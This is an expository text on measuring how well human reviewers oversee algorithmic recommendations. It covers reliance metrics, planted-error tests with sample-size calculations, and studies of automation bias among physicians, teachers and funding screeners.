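Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a model that can, as part of a study of combining independent judgements. It includes the person's own judgement before seeing the advice and assumes that she never changes her mind when the algorithm agrees with her. If *h* is her accuracy alone, HR is the rate at which she adopts right advice that contradicts her, and FAR is the rate at which she adopts wrong advice that contradicts her, then:

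- accuracy with advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *h*)*a* × HR

The abbreviations stand for hit rate and false alarm rate. A "hit" here means accepting right advice, but in the calculation for the two teams it meant a caseworker overriding a wrong recommendation. Readers comparing studies need to check which definition each one uses.

Suppose both teams would get 820 claims right without advice, and that their mistakes are independent of the algorithm's.

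| First judgement | Recommendation | Claims | Right at the end, Team A | Right at the end, Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 738 | 738 | 738 |
| Right | Wrong | 82 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 162 | 117 | 147 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All claims | | 1,000 | 885 | 945 |

Of the 70 mistakes that Team A let through, the caseworkers would have made only 18 on their own. In the other 52 cases, they had the right answer but abandoned it for the recommendation. The manager should therefore find out why they defer, and might have them record a judgement before they see the recommendation. If they had known the right answer to only 30 of those 100 claims, the recommendations would not have led them to abandon any right answers, and training would be a more promising remedy.

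Team A's HR is 72% and its FAR is 63%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.25. This d′ measures how well the caseworkers choose between their own answer and the algorithm's when the two conflict, which they do poorly. The earlier figure of 1.1 is higher because it also includes what they know about benefits claims. They are reasonably good at deciding claims themselves, and their first judgements disagree with 82% of the wrong recommendations and only 18% of the right ones.

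Berger and colleagues estimated these rates from ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. The 80% rate is not enough to establish good oversight, because people also rejected 66% of the right advice. In a typical 100 cases, the algorithm was right in about 21 disagreements and the person in 13. With advice, people ended up right in about 18 of these 34 cases, which is more than the 13 they got right at first but fewer than the 21 they would have got right by always following the algorithm. These figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the algorithm.

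The same information shows the weaknesses of two common measures of reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt advice they initially disagreed with. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement includes cases in which people would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction excludes those cases but ignores whether the advice was right. Neither measure distinguishes Team A from Team B, since both teams agree with the algorithm on 92.5% of claims and switch in 69% of disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* also uses accuracy under initial disagreement. On this measure, Team A scores 60% and Team B scores 85%, while a team that always followed the algorithm would score 66%.

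For four of their datasets, Berger and colleagues had no record of people's judgements before they saw the advice, so they compared people who saw it with a separate group who didn't. If 40% of unassisted people disagree with a recommendation and only 10% of assisted people do, they infer that 75% of those who would have disagreed adopted the recommendation. This estimates the rate for the group, but can't show whether any particular person changed her mind.

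### "Appropriate reliance"

Many researchers describe the goal as appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn this into two measures, both of which require a first judgement:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those in which they were initially wrong and the advice was right.
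- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of those in which they were initially right and the advice was wrong.

RAIR is the same quantity as Berger and colleagues' HR, and RSR is 1 − FAR. Team A has a RAIR of 0.72 and an RSR of 0.37, and Team B has a RAIR of 0.91 and an RSR of 0.73. Reporting the two measures separately lets an office see whether its reviewers are too stubborn, too deferential or both. Both exclude cases in which the reviewer's first judgement matches the advice, because nobody can infer reliance from them, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes.

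RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time. Participants who saw no explanations had an RSR of 72%, meaning that they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where it was right and the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was only 30%, so the same participants also kept their first answer in 70% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. The similarity of these rates suggests a reluctance to change answers more than an ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants who were also shown which words the software had based its verdict on had a higher RAIR, 39%, and nearly the same RSR. They were therefore somewhat better at telling right advice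 from wrong, but neither group was significantly more accurate with advice than without it.

High scores on both measures also don't guarantee a good result, since that depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it produces synergy (beating both the algorithm and the unaided person), for which they give this condition:

- RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

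IA is the number of cases in which the person is initially right and the advice is wrong, and CA is the number in which the person is initially wrong and the advice is right. The two sides of the published condition are 30 and 45 for Team A, and 60 and 15 for Team B. This is the same as the break-even condition, so meeting it shows only that review beats the algorithm. Review also beats the unaided person only if RAIR × CA exceeds (1 − RSR) × IA. An office whose caseworkers are better than its algorithm could meet the published condition and still lose accuracy by showing them the recommendations.

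Researchers also disagree about what to call the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, finds three competing views of reliance, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out how each labels every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision. If a caseworker and the algorithm independently make the same mistake and she keeps her answer, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, is left out of Schemmer and colleagues' framework, and is "detrimental reliance" under a third view, called technology dominance. Over-reliance figures from two studies may therefore cover different events.

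### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses bad decisions with bad luck. Suppose the algorithm is right on 95% of claims from seasonal workers, and a caseworker is right on 70%. If they disagree and nothing in the file shows which is right, she should follow the algorithm. Sometimes she will give up a right answer, and RSR will count that as a failure even though she made the best choice available.

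They also argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions, and Team A is an example. The team does worse than the algorithm alone, which suggests that its caseworkers should accept more recommendations. But 70 of its 115 mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations and 45 from overriding right ones, which suggests that the caseworkers should accept fewer.

Their solution is to compare reviewers with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the person's first judgement, the recommendation and the file, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone follows the algorithm. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. They then calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the algorithm as often as the real reviewers do. If the files always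 contained enough information to settle a disagreement, the office's results would be:

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the better of algorithm alone and caseworkers alone | 900 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 982 |
| Ideal decision-maker at the teams' reliance level | 975 |
| Team B | 945 |
| Team A | 885 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the algorithm in 162 of the 244 disagreements, and each team does so in 169. Relying on it slightly too often leads to a loss of 982 − 975, or seven claims, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The remaining gap is discrimination loss, which comes from following the algorithm on the wrong claims. It is 90 claims for Team A and 30 for Team B. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain over the baseline (82 claims here). Team A's discrimination loss is then 110%, since the team does worse than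 the baseline. Its caseworkers rely on the algorithm about as often as they should, but they need help choosing which claims to rely on it for.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have achieved little.

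The method's weak point is that an evaluator has to estimate what the ideal decision-maker could know. If every file is unique, a simple calculation treats the recorded outcome as something the file revealed, so the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer. The figure of 982 has this flaw. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as an upper limit and obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases and testing the estimate on data held back from the calculation. The percentages can also mislead when the possible gain is small. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on it, and dividing by a gain so close to zero makes even a small loss look large.

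The framework covers only a choice between two answers. When an algorithm recommends an amount of benefit, a caseworker can settle on a figure in between, so researchers often use the weight of advice instead, which is the distance she moves towards the recommendation divided by the original gap. If she first calculates £200, sees a recommendation of £300 and awards £250, the weight is 0.5. Like the switch fraction, the weight measures her behaviour but not whether £250 was closer than £200 to the right amount.

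Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a third experiment, in which people predicted rearrests. Those who gave a first judgement before seeing the algorithm's prediction had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the prediction straight away. Asking for a first judgement therefore seems to change the behaviour it is meant to measure. An office could limit this effect by asking for first judgements on only a random sample of claims and checking whether *d* and *f* differ on the rest.

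## Testing reviewers with planted errors

To calculate a correction rate, an office needs wrong recommendations whose right answers it knows, and a good algorithm produces few of them. If 2% of a program's recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who decides 90 claims a week sees about two mistakes a week, and nobody knows which claims they are until senior officers have reworked the files. The office can instead plant errors of its own. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends that executives who report human oversight as a safeguard plant known errors among reviewers' cases, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

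### Building the test

The tester begins by listing the errors that would do the most damage if a caseworker missed them. Successful appeals, complaints and past software faults are good sources of examples. In a benefits office, the program might match a claimant to the tax record of someone with the same name, count a year's back pay as one month's income, or treat two flatmates as a couple. The list should include wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals, because reviewers may respond to them differently.

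The mix of errors also affects the result. If caseworkers catch 90% of back-pay errors and 30% of namesake errors, a test with equal numbers of each will give a correction rate of 60%. But if 80% of the program's real mistakes are namesake errors and the rest are back-pay errors, the rate in ordinary work is 42%. The office should either plant errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur or report the correction rate for each type separately.

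Next, the tester builds cases with known answers. One way is to take closed claims that two senior officers have independently reworked, change the personal details and attach a wrong recommendation. Mistakes the program really made are better than invented ones, which may be too obvious or lack a plausible risk score and explanation. The file has to contain the evidence that would expose the mistake. Otherwise the test measures the quality of the file, which the office should know about but which isn't the caseworker's fault. Using copies of closed claims also keeps missed errors from affecting claimants' rent, but the software must still intercept each test decision before it triggers a letter or payment.

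The tester then mixes the planted cases into the ordinary queue and decides at random which caseworker gets which case, and when. Otherwise, the hardest cases might all go to the newest recruit or arrive on Friday afternoons. It helps to make two versions of each file, one with the wrong recommendation and one with the right one, and randomise which version a caseworker sees. If many caseworkers get a file wrong even with the right recommendation, the file is hard. A third version with no recommendation would show how many caseworkers get it right unaided. Including right recommendations also prevents a caseworker who overrides everything from getting a perfect score.

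Caseworkers shouldn't be able to tell which cases are tests, but small details such as an old tax year or an out-of-sequence claim number can give a test away. Keeping the whole programme secret is harder to defend, because staff who discover it may conclude that management was trying to catch them out. A reasonable compromise is to announce that tests run all year without saying when. The announcement may make people more careful, but if the tests are permanent, the extra care may last. The tester can later ask caseworkers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the results probably overstate how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

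A planted error counts as corrected only if the final decision is right, so raising an award from £200 to £250 doesn't count when the claimant is owed £400. The office should decide in advance how to count a claim that a caseworker refers to a supervisor. Anyone who scores a judgement call should not know which version of the file the caseworker saw. The office then repeats the test with new cases at intervals and whenever the software, staff or workload changes substantially.

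### How many errors to plant

If *d* is the correction rate that the office expects and *e* is the margin of error it will accept, the number of wrong recommendations it needs for 95% confidence is:

- *n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *e*²

Estimating a correction rate of 60% to within 10 points takes about 93 errors (3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01). If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the office would have to establish the right answer to about 4,650 ordinary cases to find that many. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take 369 errors, or 18,450 ordinary cases.

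The office can measure wrongful overrides without planting errors, because most ordinary recommendations are right. Senior officers can rework only the claims that caseworkers overrode, which would be about 140 files if caseworkers override 3% of 4,650 claims. The measurement is useful because, with a program this accurate, even a low rate of wrongful overrides could add more errors than caseworkers correct.

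The formula treats every planted error as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, a careful caseworker will catch most of the errors she sees and a careless one will miss most of his, so ten errors shown to one person reveal less than ten shown to ten people. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give this correlation as one reason why some trial designs produce less precise results. Survey statisticians allow for it by calculating an effective sample size. If *k* reviewers see *m* errors each, and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are (from 0 to 1), then:

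- effective sample = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 100 planted errors and a correction rate of 60%, with an invented ρ of 0.1.

| Reviewers | Errors each | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 50 | 2 | 91 | ±10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 53 | ±13 points |
| 5 | 20 | 34 | ±16 points |

Showing each person more errors can't fully make up for having too few people. With five caseworkers and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample never exceeds 50, however many errors each one sees. An office that gives each caseworker ten errors needs about 18 caseworkers to match 93 independent errors. This correction matters if the office wants to draw conclusions about reviewers in general, including next year's recruits. If the five caseworkers are its entire staff and it wants to know only about them, the simpler formula is good enough. The choice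 of files raises a similar problem, because if everyone sees the same five files, the results depend heavily on those five.

Planted errors are a poor basis for ranking individuals. If a caseworker catches six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her correction rate runs from 26% to 88%. A perfect score can also mislead when an error is serious enough that none should get through. Reviewers who catch 30 out of 30 could still miss almost 10% in the long run.

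### Keeping errors rare

To finish quickly, a tester could plant all 93 errors among 1,000 ordinary cases, but that would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to just over 10%, and caseworkers might notice and become more suspicious. Suppose they normally correct 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly override 5% of right ones. If they lowered their threshold for overriding until they wrongly overrode 15%, the signal detection model predicts that they would correct about 81% of wrong recommendations without being any better at telling right from wrong ones. The office would report a correction rate of 81%, but the rate would return to 60% after the test.

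The remedy is to spread the errors out. If 18 caseworkers each decide 90 claims and get one planted error a week, the test takes ten weeks and raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 2% to about 3%. The office should also compare the rate of wrongful overrides before and during the test, since a rise would suggest that the test has changed how the caseworkers work.

Few experiments keep errors this rare, but frequent errors don't always put people on their guard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the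 suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

The opening run of correct suggestions may have contributed to this. Early mistakes can have the opposite effect. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes made people sceptical of an algorithm and less willing to rely on it later. Testers should therefore avoid clustering planted errors at the start.

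### Deference to machines or to any bad information

Qazi, Ali and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations to measure automation bias among physicians who use it. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference sources or both. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the proposed diagnoses,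 the evidence for and against them, and the recommended next steps.

The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. The second group's results include three cases without planted errors, so they understate the errors' effect in the other three. If the cases were equally hard and the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians who received wrong advice put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time.

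The trial is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among doctors with training in AI, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that bad information from any source misleads people. A doctor might follow a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague just as readily, and no group in the trial received the same errors from a person. Every group also received recommendations, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group didn't get. A doctor who ignored the wrong advice and relied on her own knowledge could still score lower than one who was given the right answer.

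An office that wants only a correction rate can ignore this objection, since a missed error harms the claimant regardless of why the caseworker missed it. It matters more when the office looks for a remedy, such as the behavioural nudge that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested on 72 physicians. If caseworkers defer to any suggestion in a file, a warning about computers may not help much.

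Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, addressed the objection by presenting the same error as the work of either a person or a machine. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece graded one student exercise that came with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this mark to either a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. In the harsh version four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, while in the lenient version one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which was three points if the teacher accepted the proposed mark.

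| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Gap with "colleague" label | Gap with "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 as a share of the gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

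The experiment mostly supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Teachers who thought the harsh mark came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 points from the correct mark, which they could have found by counting, and labelling the harsh mark as an AI's added only 0.3 points to the error. People defer somewhat more to machines, at least when the machines are too strict, but the difference is small compared with the errors teachers made with a colleague's mark. It is uncertain how much of the 1.4-point error the proposed mark caused, because no teacher graded the exercise without one. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a further trial that includes a group with no proposed mark and varies whether the AI's suggestion is right.

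Their explanation for the effect is less convincing than the effect itself. They attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own mark, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to square with the idea that they deferred to its superior ability. The effect was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Some of the differences between these groups are uncertain, but on these results an office has little reason to exempt its most technically confident staff from testing.

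In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about urinary tract infections. They presented it either as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases. A benefits office could do the same with planted errors, attributing an error to the program in some files and to a colleague who had pre-checked the claim in others. It would have to tell its staff about the deception afterwards.

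### When the algorithm breaks down

A program that normally makes few mistakes may start making many, for instance after a faulty update. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with an AI that classifies heart sounds. The 48 participants each judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents.

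The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block and better than it in the other three, though in those three they did worse than participants judging the recordings without advice. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also their correction rate for that block, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

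Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help them reject wrong advice, but it did not improve their accuracy overall. In the last of the four blocks, this group got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The two groups' results followed significantly different patterns across the blocks. But the 13-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that classifying first lowers accuracy.

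The first judgements help to explain the failure. They did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, but participants became less confident in them. On balance, these participants gave up right answers for wrong advice, as Team A did in the benefits office. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. An office can still use first judgements to find out why its reviewers miss errors, but asking for them may not prevent the errors.

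Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 said unprompted that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed. Correcting individual errors and recognising a pattern therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a planted-error test can measure both. For example, an office could plant several namesake errors in the same week and record both how many claims the caseworkers correct and whether anyone reports a fault.

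The figures for the last block may not apply to other system breakdowns. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have influenced the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong advice. The first block contained only one wrong recommendation, too few for a reliable correction rate when the system is working normally.

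### Behaviour after months of use

The Greek teachers graded one exercise and the physicians in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes, but a caseworker may use the same program for years. Over that time, she may come to trust it and stop checking its recommendations, grow tired of false alarms and ignore it, or learn which recommendations to question. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

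They define four effects for any point in time. The table gives invented results for the benefits office in the sixth month of a trial.

| Caseworkers' experience of the program | Right decisions in month six, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 820 |
| First used it in month six | 900 |
| Used it from month one | 885 |
| Used it for five months, then lost it | 800 |

- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who have never used the program: 900 − 820 = 80 more right decisions.
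- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users: 885 − 900 = 15 fewer.
- The global effect compares long-term users with people who have never used it: 885 − 820 = 65 more. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares people who have lost the program with people who never had it: 800 − 820 = 20 fewer, which suggests that caseworkers have lost some of their own skill.

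An office that tested its staff only on their first day with the program would expect to gain 80 right decisions but gain 65. If caseworkers are instead confused by the program at first but learn to use it well, an early test could lead the office to abandon a tool that would have helped.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Some reviewers have the program throughout, some never have it, some gain access at different times, and some lose access at different times. A trial with five periods therefore has ten schedules and needs at least ten reviewers, and more for useful precision. Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many reviewers to assign to each schedule to minimize the worst-case error. The disadvantage is that fewer people contribute to each comparison, so a small office that cares only about the global effect would do better to give the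 program to half of its staff and not to the other half.

Randomising claim by claim is a common alternative, but it can give the wrong answer when people form habits. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with an algorithm more often the more they have recently used it. Suppose seeing a recommendation raises agreement by ten points at first, and constant use adds another 20. Caseworkers who see a recommendation on every claim will eventually agree 30 points more often. Those who see one on a random half of their claims get half the exposure, so they will agree only 20 points more often. The trial would therefore miss a third of the effect. The Dane County bail study randomised advice in this way. An earlier analysis of that trial found no evidence that past advice affected the judge's later decisions, though the researchers acknowledged their test might have been too weak to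 detect an effect.

Planted errors can show whether habituation affects the correction rate. If caseworkers who have just started using the program catch 60% of planted errors and those who have used it for six months catch 45%, long use has probably made the second group less likely to notice mistakes. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 170 errors in each group, or more if each caseworker reviews several of them. If every caseworker already uses the program, the office has no new users for comparison, but it can repeat the test every few months, drawing files at random from a large set so that a falling correction rate doesn't simply mean that the later files were harder.

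## Experiments that compare accuracy with and without advice

Researchers also compare people's accuracy with and without advice, or with and without the power to change it, because a correction rate from planted errors doesn't show whether decisions improve overall. Some participants followed advice closely without becoming more accurate, some ignored most of it, and some became much more accurate. Much of this variation depends on whether the person or the algorithm tends to be right when they disagree, and on whether the person can tell which is right.

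### Permission to adjust a prediction

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts about a student, such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. Before every block of five profiles, participants chose whether they wanted estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources' estimates were never more than two percentiles apart, and participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

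For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became the final prediction. The other 184 saw the estimate already filled in and could change it freely. They earned more for accurate predictions but got no feedback during the task.

Participants who could adjust the model's estimates chose the model about 73% of the time, compared with 66% for those who couldn't. They were also more confident in their predictions (48 on a 100-point scale, against 41) but slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average instead of 17.4 (p = 0.04). Nobody made predictions without an estimate, so the experiment measures the effect of review and not the value of the advice.

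These participants changed 63% of all estimates, and they changed the model's about as often as the other person's. Their changes to the model's estimates were slightly smaller, averaging about 10.5 percentiles compared with 11.4 for the person's. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as automation bias, but a difference of less than one percentile is small. Predictions based on the model's estimates were also not significantly less accurate than those based on the other person's.

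Sele and Chugunova found that participants changed the least accurate estimates less often, and by smaller amounts, than the others. They counted an estimate as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as the worst quarter were. Participants changed 60% of these estimates and 64% of the rest. The changes were 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for the others. This happened whether the estimate came from the model or from a person.

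One reason may be that participants had no information that the model lacked. A large error usually meant that a student had done far better or worse than the profile suggested, which participants could not tell from what was on the screen. A caseworker with payslips that the program never processed has a better chance of noticing a serious mistake. The lack of extra information explains why participants were no better at spotting large errors, but not why they intervened less. They also tended to leave very low and very high estimates alone, which could account for part of the pattern if those estimates were further from the truth.

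If the participants' changes had been unrelated to the students' real ranks, and if errors and changes had both followed a normal curve, the average error would have risen to about 19.4 percentiles. It was actually 18.0, which suggests that participants knew something useful but changed too many estimates by too much.

Sele and Chugunova describe a trade-off between accuracy and people's willingness to use an algorithm. In their experiment, human review raised the average error by 0.6 percentiles and the model's use by seven percentage points. The greater use did not affect accuracy because the alternative was equally good. If review had the same effects elsewhere, the extra use would compensate for the added error only if the model were about nine percentiles more accurate than the alternative (0.6 / 0.07). An organisation that keeps human review mainly to persuade staff to accept a program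 should therefore check how many more of them use it when review is allowed.

### Explanations in a funding competition

MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises, receives more applications than its staff can easily screen. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help. They drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries in a 2024 health competition and asked 228 people to decide which should reach the next round. The screeners were 72 MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates and 156 students or recent graduates.

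*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which screeners made 3,002 decisions on proposals. Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: with no AI recommendation, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, or with that recommendation and a written explanation. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28. A timer gave screeners two and a half minutes per proposal.

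| Share of decisions that matched the AI's | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals the AI would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Proposals the AI would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The first column shows how often screeners agreed with the AI by coincidence, since they hadn't seen its recommendation. Advice raised agreement by about 10 percentage points on proposals the AI would pass and by more than 20 on those it would reject. The later paper's statement that people with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with it probably refers to the 19-point rise from 54% to 73%.

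Explanations mattered most when screeners had little to check them against. Seeing an explanation made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when it rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, such as overall quality, but made no significant difference when it rejected one for a factual reason, such as the lack of a prototype. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Lane and colleagues judged the quality of these decisions by comparing them with experts' ratings of the same proposals. They found that screeners did better with either kind of AI advice than without it, but that explanations did not improve their decisions further. A later version of the paper may be less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026) quotes it in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* as finding that recommendations alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations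 do not". This could mean that explanations added nothing to the recommendations, or that they cancelled the benefit.

The explanations also changed which mistakes people made. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, discussed proposals that the AI rejected but the experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode these wrong rejections 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw an explanation.

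That figure may rest on very few proposals. When screeners saw an explanation, the override rate across all the AI's rejections, right and wrong, fell only from about 40% to about 35%. If explanations didn't make screeners more likely to override right rejections, at most about an eighth (5/40) of the 28 rejections can have been wrong, which is three or four. This limit is rough because the figures are rounded and come from different accounts of the study. But a few unusually persuasive explanations could have produced much of the effect.

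The evidence on wrong approvals is weaker. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's article on the revised paper, reports that explanations reduced the number of weak proposals that screeners approved. That would fit the rise in wrong rejections, since people who reject more proposals usually wrongly approve fewer. But the article contains at least one misreading. It gives 67% as the rate at which screeners accepted the AI's recommendations, although that average includes people who never saw them.

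If wrong rejections rose and wrong approvals fell, the explanations mainly made screeners stricter. Whether this is harmful depends on the consequences of each mistake. In a first round, a wrong rejection ends a good proposal's chances, while a wrong approval takes up some of a judge's reading time. In a fraud check that only decides which files an investigator opens, a wrong approval could be the more harmful mistake.

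Time pressure may explain part of the result. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria, so an average reader would need more than two and a half minutes to read the explanations. Screeners took no longer when they had explanations, so reading them left less time for the proposal. When the AI rejected a proposal for a factual reason, screeners who clicked around the screen more were more likely to override the rejection, especially if they had an explanation. Clicking may have helped them find mistakes, or screeners who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to look for evidence.

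*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides more direct evidence about attention, using eye tracking. People who received explanations of suggested changes to a shift plan looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. Several participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but participants overall accepted about as many suggestions with explanations as without and were no more confident. An explanation can therefore lead people to check the plan less even when it doesn't visibly change how often they accept suggestions.

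### Professionals who made little use of advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions without AI, with recommendations from a fair program, or with recommendations from a discriminatory one. They followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

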